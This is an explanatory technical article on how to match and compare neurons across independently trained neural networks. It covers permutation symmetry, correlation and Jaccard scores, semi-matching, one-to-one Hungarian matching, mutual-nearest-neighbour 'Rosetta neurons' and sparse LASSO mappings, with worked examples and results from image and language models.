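# Comparing Neurons Across Neural Networks: Matching Rules, Conflicting Requirements and Criteria for Choosing a Metric

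## Why neurons must be matched before networks can be compared

An artificial neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made of units called neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant (its bias), applies a fixed nonlinear function and sends the result on. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them. Two networks with the same design and training data but different random starts (different "seeds") end up with different weights. Researchers want to know whether such networks still have the same neurons, for example whether both have a neuron that responds to commas.

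In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starts. The copies classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation images correctly. Networks with such similar accuracy could have learned nearly identical features, or quite different ones that work equally well. To find out which, we have to match neurons across the networks. Their numbering doesn't help, because neuron 17 in one network has no reason to correspond to neuron 17 in another.

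### Swapping two neurons changes nothing

Take a layer with two neurons, one input $x$ and one output:

$$f(x) = a_1\,\sigma(w_1x + b_1) + a_2\,\sigma(w_2x + b_2)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, $w$ and $b$ are a neuron's incoming weight and bias, and $a$ is its outgoing weight. Let $\sigma$ be ReLU, let neuron 1 compute ReLU($x$) with outgoing weight 2, and let neuron 2 compute ReLU($x-1$) with outgoing weight −3. For $x=2$ the activations are 2 and 1, and the output is 2·2 − 3·1 = 1. Now exchange the neurons, each taking its outgoing weight along. The activations become 1 and 2, the output is −3·1 + 2·2 = 1 again, and the same holds for every other $x$, because only the order of two terms in a sum has changed. (If the outgoing weights stay behind, the output becomes 2·1 − 3·2 = −4.)

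Such a reordering is called a permutation, and the network's permutation symmetry is the property that its function stays the same under it. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) gives a short proof for deep networks. If layer $i$ computes $A_i = \sigma(W_iA_{i-1})$, each weight matrix $W_i$ becomes $P_i^{\top}W_iP_{i-1}$, where each $P_i$ is a permutation matrix (a single 1 in every row and column, zeros elsewhere) and the input and output keep their order. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so reordering before or after it gives the same result, and each layer's weights undo the reordering of the previous layer. In a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position of an image, the argument applies to whole channels, so from here on a "neuron" in a convolutional layer means a channel.

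A layer of $N$ neurons therefore has $N!$ equivalent orderings, or about 10<sup>150</sup> for the 96 channels in the first layer of Li and colleagues' networks. Training is equally likely to produce any of them, since the starting weights of all neurons in a layer normally come from the same distribution. This is why most similarity measures ignore neuron order, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*.

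Other changes besides reordering also leave a network's function intact. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) lists several for networks with one hidden layer. For example, the function stays the same if a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias are tripled and its outgoing weights are divided by three, or if a neuron is split into two copies that divide its outgoing weights between them. Duplicates can make it impossible to pair identical neurons one to one. Suppose one network has two copies of neuron A and one of neuron B, while another has one A and two Bs, and the total outgoing weights for each kind of neuron are the same in both networks. The two networks compute exactly the same function, but every reordering pairs some A with a B.

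### Activations as data

Most work compares activations because the weights are hard to compare directly. Researchers run the same $M$ inputs through both networks and record a layer's responses in two matrices. In the notation of *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023), $X$ has $M$ rows and $N_x$ columns, and $Y$ has $M$ rows and $N_y$ columns. Each row holds the whole layer's response to one input. Each column holds one neuron's responses to all the inputs, called its tuning curve, a term from neuroscience. A channel in a convolutional layer responds at many positions, so Li and colleagues treated each combination of image and position as a separate sample.

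Here is an invented case with four inputs and two neurons in each network:

| Input | X, neuron 1 | X, neuron 2 | Y, neuron 1 | Y, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 3 |

The second neuron of X and the first of Y respond to the same inputs, though on different scales. To remove such differences one first centres each column, subtracting its mean, and then divides it by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Both of these neurons turn into (−½, ½, −½, ½). After this treatment the inner product of two columns, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, is their Pearson correlation:

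$$r_{ij} = x_i^{\top}y_j$$

Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on either neuron's mean or scale. In the example, neuron 1 of X has correlation 0 with neuron 1 of Y and 0.89 with neuron 2 of Y. Neuron 2 of X has correlation 1 with neuron 1 of Y and 0.45 with neuron 2 of Y. For the same data, the average correlation is 0.22 if the neurons are paired by number and 0.95 if they are paired crosswise.

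Some measures rescale the whole matrix by a single factor instead of rescaling each column. This preserves differences in how much neurons vary, but lets the neurons that vary most dominate the result. Rescaling each column gives a neuron that barely varies the same weight as one that varies widely.

### Three choices behind every matching

A neuron-matching measure turns two such matrices into one number using rules for how to score a pair of neurons, which pairings to allow, and how to combine the scores.

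Pearson correlation is the usual score for a pair of neurons. Li and colleagues also tried mutual information, which measures how much knowing one neuron's activation tells about the other's and so detects nonlinear relations too. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same, so the choice of score made little difference, at least in those networks. The squared distance between tuning curves is equivalent to correlation once the columns have unit length, because $\|x_i-y_j\|^2 = 2-2r_{ij}$, so a smaller distance means a higher correlation. The treatment of sign matters more. In a network that uses tanh (an S-shaped function symmetric about zero), flipping the sign of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged but turns a correlation of 1 into −1. It seems reasonable to count such a pair as a match by scoring it with the absolute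 value of the correlation. ReLU neurons do not have this sign symmetry.

The measures differ most in which pairings they allow. A measure may give every neuron exactly one partner, let several neurons share a partner, combine a few neurons to predict one, or split a neuron's weight among several partners.

Researchers usually combine the scores of the chosen pairs by averaging them. The average is the same whether every neuron in a layer has a match at 0.5 or half the neurons match perfectly and the other half not at all. Counting the pairs that score above a threshold distinguishes these two cases, but requires choosing the threshold.

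### Scores, distances and rotations

A similarity score rises as two layers become more alike, usually up to 1. A distance falls, and reaches 0 when the layers are the same apart from whatever differences one has decided to ignore, such as neuron order. Either is symmetric if comparing X with Y gives the same value as comparing Y with X. A distance satisfies the triangle inequality if going through a third network is never a shortcut:

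$$d(X,Y) \le d(X,Z) + d(Z,Y)$$

Strictly speaking, a metric is a distance that is symmetric, satisfies the triangle inequality, and is 0 only for layers that count as the same. Researchers often use the word for any of these measures.

The triangle inequality lets us conclude that X and Y resemble each other when both resemble Z, but dissimilarities based on correlation can violate it. The two neurons of X in the table have a correlation of 0, and a third neuron $z$, proportional to the sum of their normalised tuning curves, has a correlation of 0.71 with each. If we use $1-r$ as a distance, $z$ is 0.29 from both neurons, but they are 1 apart, which is more than 0.29 + 0.29 = 0.58. The angle between tuning curves satisfies the inequality, since 45° + 45° = 90°. The same problem occurs with whole networks. In *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), Alex Williams and colleagues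 tested a dissimilarity built directly from correlations and found violations for 17 of 1,128 network pairs in one dataset and for 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs in another. They also fixed the problem by using the angle.

If each neuron is an axis, each input is a point whose coordinates are the neurons' activations. Rotating these points about the origin mixes the neurons but preserves all distances and angles between inputs. With normalised columns, the four inputs in the table are the corners of a square in X's activation space. Rotating the square by 45° keeps its shape, but one of the new axes now represents $z$, and no original neuron has a correlation above 0.71 with any rotated neuron.

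Rotating the neuron axes multiplies $X$ by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which satisfies $Q^{\top}Q = I$. Orthogonal matrices also include reflections and permutations. A measure that is unchanged by all orthogonal matrices is therefore unchanged by reordering neurons, but a measure that is unchanged by reordering can still change under rotation. Researchers disagree about whether a rotation of the neuron axes should count as a difference between networks.

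### Measures that pair no neurons

Four widely used measures avoid matching by comparing whole populations of neurons.

- Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, measures how well the table of similarities between all pairs of inputs in one network agrees with the same table for the other.
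- Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, also builds these two tables and then correlates their entries.
- Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) measures how strongly weighted sums of one network's neurons can correlate with weighted sums of the other's.
- Procrustes distance measures how far apart the two activation matrices remain after the best possible rotation or reflection of one onto the other.

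CKA is the clearest example of a measure that needs no matching. Kornblith and colleagues show that, in linear CKA, comparing the two tables of inner products between inputs is equivalent to summing the squared inner products of every neuron in X with every neuron in Y. Because the sum includes every pair, there is no need to work out which neurons correspond.

Khosla and Williams describe all four measures as rotation-invariant. Klabunde and colleagues add that, for RSA, this depends on how one scores the similarity of two inputs. Euclidean distance does not change under rotation, but Pearson correlation taken across neurons generally does, because it subtracts each input's mean activation and a rotation changes that mean.

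### What depends on the choice

Kornblith and colleagues call measuring the similarity of representations "an ill-defined problem" because it is unclear which aspects of a representation should count. That may be tolerable for some purposes, but it is less so in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by working out what its parts compute, often by slow manual study of a single model. The field relies on a universality hypothesis, that similar networks trained on similar data form similar features and circuits (groups of connected components that together do some job). *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that if this is true, work on one small model may carry over to larger ones. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) also consider the opposite case. If the details differ completely from model to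 model, it makes less sense to study them by hand and more sense to build automated methods that work at a higher level.

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) observes that when researchers identify a circuit in the language model GPT-2 Small, they typically do not know whether it exists in a model trained with another seed. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, adds that it is not obvious what such a check should look for. His examples are attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words. A head's number within its layer is as arbitrary as a neuron's, so a finding about "layer 3, head 1" cannot carry over as stated. The properties that might carry over are the head's function, its depth in the network, the stage of training at which it appears, its relations to other components, or its place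 in weight space. Trott tracked heads that attend to the preceding token (a word or piece of a word) in nine seeds of each of four model sizes. The heads emerged at much the same stage of training in all of them, after roughly a thousand steps, but their positions varied considerably more.

Networks trained the same way can differ even in how many attention heads they need for a task. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined five models, trained with the same recipe but different random seeds, on choosing the right name to complete a sentence. At one threshold for how well a set of heads must perform the task, some models needed two heads and others needed three.

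Disagreements about universality can also depend on what one compares. Earlier work had found small networks that learned apparently unrelated circuits for modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), an apparent counterexample to universality. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examined those networks and showed that, under certain conditions on their learned embeddings, their activations before the nonlinearity all form shapes with equivalent geometry. Comparing shapes does not guarantee agreement either. Theiss and colleagues present networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated tables of similarities between inputs.

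Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching individual neurons under conditions chosen to favour agreement, using models with the same architecture and data but five different random seeds. They correlated every pair of neurons across the models over 100 million tokens and took each neuron's highest correlation in each of the other models. They called a neuron universal if these correlations were, on average, more than 0.5 above a baseline of randomly mixed neurons. Between 1% and 5% of neurons met this criterion. They acknowledge that no principled threshold exists, and their rule allows any number of neurons to be matched to the same partner.

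## Pairing neurons one-to-one or with their best partner

The obvious alternative to letting neurons share a partner, as Gurnee and colleagues did, is to give every neuron a partner of its own. The two rules can disagree even on very small layers. Suppose layers X and Y have three neurons each, with these correlations between their tuning curves:

| | Y1 | Y2 | Y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X1** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
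| **X2** | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **X3** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

Semi-matching takes the largest entry in each row:

$$s(X \to Y) = \frac{1}{N_x}\sum_i \max_j r_{ij}$$

The largest entry in each of the three rows is in the first column, so X1, X2 and X3 all have Y1 as their partner, and the score is (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.2)/3 = 0.65. Starting from Y, we take the largest entry in each column instead. Y1 and Y2 then have X1 as their partner, Y3 has X2, and the score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.633.

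So semi-matching is not symmetric. The difference is small here, but it can be large. If both neurons of one layer respond to commas, while another layer has one such neuron and one that is uncorrelated with it, the score is 1 from the first layer and 0.5 from the second. Averaging the two directions gives a symmetric 0.75, but hides the fact that only one of the layers has a neuron without a counterpart. (Semi-matching also favours wide layers, which offer more candidates for each maximum.)

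One-to-one matching looks for the permutation $\pi$ that gives the highest average when no partner is shared:

$$m(X,Y) = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_{i,\pi(i)}$$

Two sets of three neurons can be paired one-to-one in six ways. The best pairing is X1–Y2, X2–Y1, X3–Y3, with a score of (0.8 + 0.85 + 0.15)/3 = 0.60. X1 is not paired with its best partner, Y1, because switching to Y2 lowers X1's correlation by only 0.1, whereas X2's would fall from 0.85 to 0.3 without Y1. Picking the highest correlation in the table, then the highest among the remaining neurons, and so on, would pair X1 with Y1, X2 with Y2 and X3 with Y3, for a score of only 0.45.

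A neuron's one-to-one partner therefore depends on the rest of the layer. All else equal, X1 would keep Y1 if the correlation between X2 and Y1 were below 0.4. The row maximum is better for finding which neuron in Y most resembles X1. Reordering all of Y so that its neurons line up with those of X requires a one-to-one matching, since a permutation cannot use Y1 three times.

For layers of equal size, semi-matching never scores lower than one-to-one matching, because a one-to-one pairing takes one entry from each row of the similarity matrix, and that entry cannot exceed the row's maximum. The same holds for columns. A higher semi-matching score is therefore not evidence that the rule has detected more similarity. The gap between the two scores measures how much semi-matching gains from letting neurons share partners, and it is zero if every neuron has a different best partner.

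One-to-one matching and semi-matching score duplicate neurons differently. In the earlier pair of equivalent networks, one has neurons A, A and B, and the other has A, B and B. If A and B are uncorrelated, semi-matching gives 1 in both directions, while one-to-one matching gives 0.67. Semi-matching seems better here because the networks are equivalent, but it would also give 1 in both directions if one layer had 99 As and one B and the other had the reverse. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether we want to compare how many neurons respond to a feature.

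### Finding the best one-to-one matching

Even a layer of 96 channels has too many permutations to try them all. Finding the best one is an instance of the assignment problem, which asks for the cheapest way to assign $N$ workers to $N$ jobs and can be solved exactly in polynomial time. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) uses the best-known method, the Hungarian algorithm, whose running time grows as $N^3$. Harold Kuhn developed it in 1955 from earlier work by Dénes Kőnig and Jenő Egerváry.

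The algorithm minimises a total cost, so we first replace each correlation $r$ with $1-r$. Next, we subtract the smallest cost in each row from the whole row. Every one-to-one pairing uses exactly one entry per row, so this lowers the total of every pairing by the same amount, and the best one stays the best. The zeros now mark each X neuron's favourite partner. In the example they all lie in the Y1 column, as in semi-matching. Doing the same for the columns gives:

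| | Y1 | Y2 | Y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X1** | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| **X2** | 0 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| **X3** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last step is to pick three zeros with no two in the same row or column. X2 has a zero only under Y1, which leaves Y2 for X1 and Y3 for X3. The entries for this pairing in the new table sum to zero, and since no entry is negative, no other pairing can have a lower total.

Larger tables often have no such set of zeros at this stage. The algorithm then covers all the zeros with as few horizontal and vertical lines as possible. It subtracts the smallest uncovered entry from every uncovered entry, adds it to every entry where two lines cross, and searches for such a set again.

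For a fully connected layer of 4,096 neurons, $N^3$ is about 7 × 10<sup>10</sup>, which is manageable. Li and colleagues instead credit the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, which in its standard form maximises the number of pairs and ignores their weights. The Hungarian algorithm is therefore a better choice for repeating the analysis.

### How well two image classifiers match

The comparison of the two rules goes back to Li and colleagues, who trained four networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks are variants of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected ones. To run the original AlexNet on two graphics processors, its designers had connected channels in some layers to only half of the previous layer's channels. Li and colleagues removed this restriction because they wanted to study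 only groupings that arise in training.

They recorded every channel's activations over the whole ImageNet validation set. Each image gives 55 × 55 = 3,025 samples per channel in conv1 and 13 × 13 = 169 in conv3 to conv5. They then correlated channels in the same layer of different networks. They report pairings between Net1 and Net2, two of the four networks.

One-to-one matching and semi-matching give most conv1 channels the same partner, especially where the correlation is high. Correlations under semi-matching range from nearly 1 to about 0.3, and the best pairs respond to almost identical image patches. Where the partners differ, the one-to-one partner is often a much worse match.

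Matching is harder in later layers. This table gives the share of Net1 channels without a partner in Net2 above a correlation of 0.5, with the approximate number of channels worked out from the share:

| Layer | Channels | No partner above 0.5 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 16 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 95 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 242 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 353 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 192 |

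A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient threshold, since a linear function of one neuron then explains only a quarter of the other's variance. Li and colleagues don't say which matching rule they used for the count. If they matched channels one-to-one, some of these channels may have a good partner that was assigned to another channel. They also describe conv5, like conv1, as having high average correlations, which is hard to reconcile with the 75%. They conclude from the same results that the first two layers are more alike across networks than the last three.

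Li and colleagues suggest that one-to-one matching sometimes does much worse than best-partner matching because the networks use different numbers of neurons to cover the same subspace (the set of all weighted sums of some group of neurons). For example, Net1 might have six filters for human faces where Net2 has five. Five of the six can then be paired with their nearest counterparts, but the sixth is paired with an almost unrelated filter.

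The same thing happens when three neurons in X depend on only two in Y. Let Y1 and Y2 be uncorrelated, and let X contain a copy of each plus a third neuron $z$ proportional to their sum, which has a correlation of 0.71 with both. Y's third neuron is unrelated to all of these. One-to-one matching pairs the copies and leaves $z$ with the unrelated neuron, for an average correlation of 0.67. Semi-matching from X pairs $z$ with Y1 or Y2 instead, for an average of 0.90. Neither rule reveals that $z$ is exactly a weighted sum of Y1 and Y2. Li and colleagues also looked for such sums by predicting each neuron from a few in the other network.

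Li and colleagues found some direct support for unequal numbers when they clustered the neurons of both networks by correlation. One cluster, for example, contains four neurons from Net1 and three from Net2 that all respond to green objects. However, unequal numbers explain the gap between the two rules better than they explain neurons that have no good partner under either rule. If the sixth face filter closely resembled one of the other five, semi-matching would still find it a good partner. A neuron whose best correlation is 0.3 must either be a mixture of several neurons in the other network or represent something the other network lacks. Li and colleagues initially interpreted the low correlations as a sign of rare features that networks do not always learn, but they later allowed for both possibilities.

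### Mutual nearest neighbours

A third rule pairs two neurons only if each is the other's best partner, meaning their correlation is the largest in both its row and its column. In the example at the start of this section, X1–Y1 is the only such pair. The rule is stricter than semi-matching because the choice of best partner must be mutual, and stricter than one-to-one matching because it can leave neurons unpaired. But one-to-one matching does not always include these mutual pairs, and in this example it does not pair X1 with Y1.

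The mutual nearest neighbour rule allows only exclusive pairs, but the paired neurons need not be very similar. If the correlation between X3 and Y3 were 0.25 instead of 0.15, they would become mutual nearest neighbours, while X2 and Y1, at 0.85, would still not count. One of two near-duplicate neurons can therefore go unmatched because the other correlates slightly more strongly with the same partner.

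In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) used this rule to study how the number of shared neurons changes with model size. They call neurons in such pairs Rosetta neurons, a name from a 2023 paper on vision models by Dravid and others. The language models came from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5) and had between about 100 million and 30 billion parameters. Each comparison used models of similar size from different families.

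These neurons are in the models' MLP layers, which process each token separately. Unlike Li and colleagues, Dravid and colleagues compared every MLP neuron in one model with every MLP neuron in the other, regardless of layer. They computed the correlations over about 10 million tokens. Different models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers averaged activations over stretches of text that start and end at token boundaries in both models.

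The image experiments paired diffusion models, which generate pictures, with models that analyse pictures. The models ranged from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters, and each comparison used 50,000 generated images.

In both domains the number of Rosetta neurons grew as a power of the number of neurons $x$:

$$|\mathcal{R}| = c\,x^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7$$

The language models range from about 40 thousand to 2 million neurons, a fifty-fold increase. With exponents of 0.5 to 0.7, the number of Rosetta neurons grows 7- to 15-fold over that range, while their share of all neurons falls to 14–31% of its starting value. The fits look excellent, with $R^2$ around 0.99, but each curve fits two parameters to only three to six model sizes.

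Counting mutual pairs says little without a check against chance. In a large table of independent random numbers, about half the rows would contain one. Dravid and colleagues ran the same procedure on untrained networks and found few matches and no systematic growth with size. They also shuffled the input positions for one model of each pair, which left only about 20 to 100 matches. (This is far below half, presumably because real neurons are not independent and many of them have the same best partner.)

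The trend also held under a looser rule that only requires each neuron to be among the other's $k$ best partners. This rule increased the number of pairs but left the exponents in a similar range. The DINOv3 model family was an exception and showed no steady growth. Its training adds constraints on intermediate representations, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that these constraints change how features are organised across neurons.

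Which neurons match depends partly on the inputs. Dravid and colleagues compared two image-analysis models on real pictures and on generated ones. The generated pictures produced about 93% as many matches as the real ones, but the overlap between the two sets of matched neurons was only about 0.8 (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one).

There is some evidence that the rule picks out unusual neurons. Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a given neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them. With larger vision models, the share of neurons with a single feature rose among Rosetta neurons and fell among the rest. In another test, they used one Rosetta neuron from a Pythia model to pick out JavaScript from code in several languages. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1, was 0.98.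 A non-Rosetta neuron that also activates on JavaScript scored 0.09, hardly better than the 0.06 of random selection. This test compared only two neurons, so it doesn't show how selective Rosetta neurons usually are.

To explain the power law, Dravid and colleagues propose a model based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. They suppose that the importance of the $r$-th most important feature falls off as $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1, and that a network with $N$ neurons has a budget proportional to $N$ for keeping features separate. Under the best allocation, the number of features that largely have a neuron to themselves grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, so the measured exponents correspond to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. The other neurons mix features in ways particular to each network. If this is right, two networks can represent the same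 features even though most of their neurons have no mutual partner. The number of Rosetta neurons would then measure how many features the networks isolate in single neurons, not how many they share.

The Hungarian algorithm is also too slow to be practical at this scale, because its running time grows as $N^3$, which is 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> for 2 million neurons. Once the correlations are known, finding mutual nearest neighbours takes only the maximum of each row and column of the correlation matrix.

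### Scoring a pair of neurons

All three rules start from a table of scores, which need not be correlations. Correlation ignores scale, which matters in practice because similar neurons can have very different average activations. In conv2, the most active horizontal-line detector in Li and colleagues' Net1 has an average activation of 121.8, while similar channels in two of the other networks average about 27. Correlation can still match them closely. That seems right for comparing what neurons respond to, since the next layer's weights can make up for the difference in scale.

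Correlation also misses nonlinear relations. If one neuron has activations 0, 1 and 2 on three inputs and another has 1, 0 and 1, their correlation is zero, even though the first neuron's activation determines the second's. Mutual information detects this dependence. To estimate it, Li and colleagues took 60,000 random samples of activations and divided each neuron's range into bins that each held 5% of the values, with a separate bin for values at or near zero, which are common after ReLU. They describe the results as qualitatively the same as with correlation, but they show only the eight best and eight worst matches in conv1 and conv2, so the check is weaker evidence about neurons in between or in later layers.

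Detecting more relations may not be an advantage. The next layer takes weighted sums of activations, and multiplying by a weight and adding a constant cannot turn 0, 1, 2 into 1, 0, 1. If a match should mean that one neuron could replace the other after rescaling, a zero score for this pair is correct.

Kutomanov proposes to compare only where neurons are active. A ReLU neuron is active on one side of a flat boundary in the layer's input space. Kutomanov calls this side the neuron's activation region and estimates it on a sample of inputs. If $S_i$ and $S_j$ are the sets of sampled inputs that activate two neurons, the distance between them is the Jaccard distance:

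$$d_{ij} = 1 - \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i \cup S_j|}$$

The distance between two neurons is 0 if the same inputs activate both and 1 if no input activates both. It satisfies the triangle inequality and doesn't change when a neuron's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by a positive number. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total distance, and the average over the pairs is the distance between the layers. Before matching, Kutomanov removes neurons that are always or never active on the sample and merges those with identical activation sets. Merging solves the problem of the two As and two Bs but ignores how many copies of a neuron each network has.

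How much the score loses by ignoring activation strength depends on the layer. In the first layer, both networks receive the same inputs, and two neurons with exactly the same activation region have proportional activations, so their correlation is also 1. Deeper layers receive different inputs in the two networks, so two neurons with the same activation region need not have proportional activations. For example, if two neurons have activations (0, 1, 2, 9) and (0, 9, 2, 1) on four images, the same three images activate both, so their Jaccard distance is 0, but their correlation is −0.28.

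Kutomanov tested the method on two networks with two inputs and a single hidden layer of 32 neurons, trained to tell whether a point lies inside an ellipse. Both were about 99% accurate. Over 16,000 points, the distance between their hidden layers was 0.156, or 0.170 with a compressed version of the activation sets that requires less computation. Kutomanov interprets 0.170 as relatively high similarity, but this is hard to judge without a comparison with untrained networks. For points spread evenly over a disc, two neurons whose boundaries cross at the centre at an angle of 15° have a distance of 0.154. If 32 neurons point in random directions in a plane, neighbouring directions are about 11° apart on average, so even unrelated layers of this kind could contain many close pairs.

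## Predicting one neuron from a few others

A neuron that has no good partner in another network may still be an exact mixture of several neurons there. Let $a$ and $b$ be two uncorrelated tuning curves, centred and of unit length. Network X has one neuron for each of them, and network Y has these two neurons instead:

$$y_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

The correlations between the networks are:

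| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| $b$ | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The best one-to-one matching pairs $a$ with $y_2$ and $b$ with $y_1$, for a score of 0.71. Semi-matching also gives 0.71 in both directions. But two neurons from either network together predict each neuron in the other perfectly, since $a = (y_1+y_2)/\sqrt2$ and $b = (y_1-y_2)/\sqrt2$.

Suppose $a$ responds to red objects and $b$ to round ones. Then $y_1$ responds most to objects that are both red and round, and $y_2$ to red objects that aren't round. Someone who studied Y one neuron at a time would describe it very differently from X, and switching off a single neuron in Y couldn't remove only the information about redness. The score of 0.71 reflects this difference, while the perfect prediction reflects that the next layer, with suitable weights, could compute exactly the same things from X as from Y.

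Asking both questions of the same data can be useful. Kar and DiCarlo did so with recordings from eight macaques that viewed 640 images. The recordings came from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. They used one-to-one matching to look for exact counterparts of neurons and linear regression to test whether one animal's responses are a linear transformation of another's.

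### From dense regression to a single partner

A few-to-one mapping predicts a target neuron $y_j$ as a weighted sum of source neurons $x_i$. Ordinary regression usually gives every source neuron some weight. The LASSO, a standard statistical method, adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (an L1 penalty):

$$\min_{w}\ \Big\|y_j-\sum_i w_{ij}x_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_{ij}|$$

With $\lambda=0$ this is ordinary regression. A larger $\lambda$ sets more of the weights to exactly zero. The effect is easiest to see if the source neurons are uncorrelated and all tuning curves have unit length. Without a penalty, each weight then equals the source neuron's correlation with the target. The penalty moves each weight towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and stops at zero. For three source neurons with correlations of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 with the target, this gives:

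| $\lambda$ | Weights | Neurons used | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.8, 0.3, 0 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 1.8 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

At $\lambda=0.8$ only the best neuron remains, and the error is 0.35. If that neuron kept its original weight of 0.9, the error would be 0.19. The penalty thus lowers accuracy both by removing neurons and by shrinking the remaining weights.

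As the penalty grows, the last neuron to keep a weight is the one with the strongest correlation with the target, positive or negative. Because the LASSO fits each target separately, several targets can keep the same source neuron. A strong penalty therefore leads to semi-matching with the sign ignored, rather than one-to-one matching. It also doesn't always leave a single partner. In the example with $a$ and $b$, both have the same correlation with $y_1$, so their weights shrink together and reach zero at the same $\lambda$.

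### Sparse mappings between image classifiers

Li and colleagues trained such mappings from Net1 to Net2, two of their four image classifiers, for each convolutional layer. A mapping used the same weights at every position in the image and took activations after the ReLU. They centred all channels and gave them equal variance. These are the average prediction errors for some of the penalties they tried:

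| Layer | No penalty | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−2</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.484 |
| conv2 | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.392 | 0.518 |
| conv3 | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.462 | 0.497 |
| conv4 | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.489 |
| conv5 | 0.484 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.478 |

In conv1 and conv2, a penalty of 0.001 reduces accuracy only slightly, even though it sets most weights to zero. For conv2, it leaves an average of 2.5 source neurons per target. For conv1, Li and colleagues preferred a stronger penalty of about 0.0025, which leaves 4.7 source neurons out of 96. They conclude that one or a few neurons are enough to predict each neuron in the other network.

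This conclusion is stronger for conv1 than for conv2. Under strong penalties, the errors level off near 0.5. This is probably the error from predicting every channel's mean, because the normalisation makes the squared length of a layer's activations about 1 per image and squared-error losses often include a factor of ½. If so, the conv1 mapping with 4.7 neurons, which has an error of 0.235, explains about half the variance, while the conv2 mapping with 2.5 neurons explains only about a fifth. The smaller number of neurons for conv2 therefore isn't evidence that its neurons are closer to having single counterparts.

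Li and colleagues relate these results to an old debate about whether neural networks use local or distributed codes:

- In a local code, individual neurons matter enough that different networks learn them again. Good one-to-one matches suggest a local code.
- In a slightly distributed code, a neuron has no good single partner, but a few neurons in the other network predict it well.
- In a fully distributed code, good predictions need most of the layer. A neuron is then just one of many possible axes for describing the layer's activity.

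They conclude that the first two layers use a mix of local and slightly distributed codes. But a sparse mapping describes only how two networks relate, not how either represents features by itself. In the example with $a$ and $b$, each network is a slightly distributed version of the other, and the mapping is equally sparse in both directions. To call X's code the local one, we would need another reason to prefer its neurons, such as finding them in other networks.

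### Why prediction fails in deeper layers

Even without a penalty, the mappings for conv3 to conv5 do little better than predicting the mean. Li and colleagues did not fully understand why, but suggested that the representations may be unique to each network or that training may have found poor mappings.

The table gives some evidence of poor training, because a small penalty lowers the error in every layer. On the data used for fitting, a penalty can only raise the error of the best solution. Either the mappings without a penalty had not finished training after 4,500 iterations, or they overfitted and the errors were measured on other data. Overfitting seems unlikely, since each target in these layers has at most 384 weights and the validation images provide millions of samples. Ordinary regression has an exact solution, so it would be easy to check how much of the failure comes from training.

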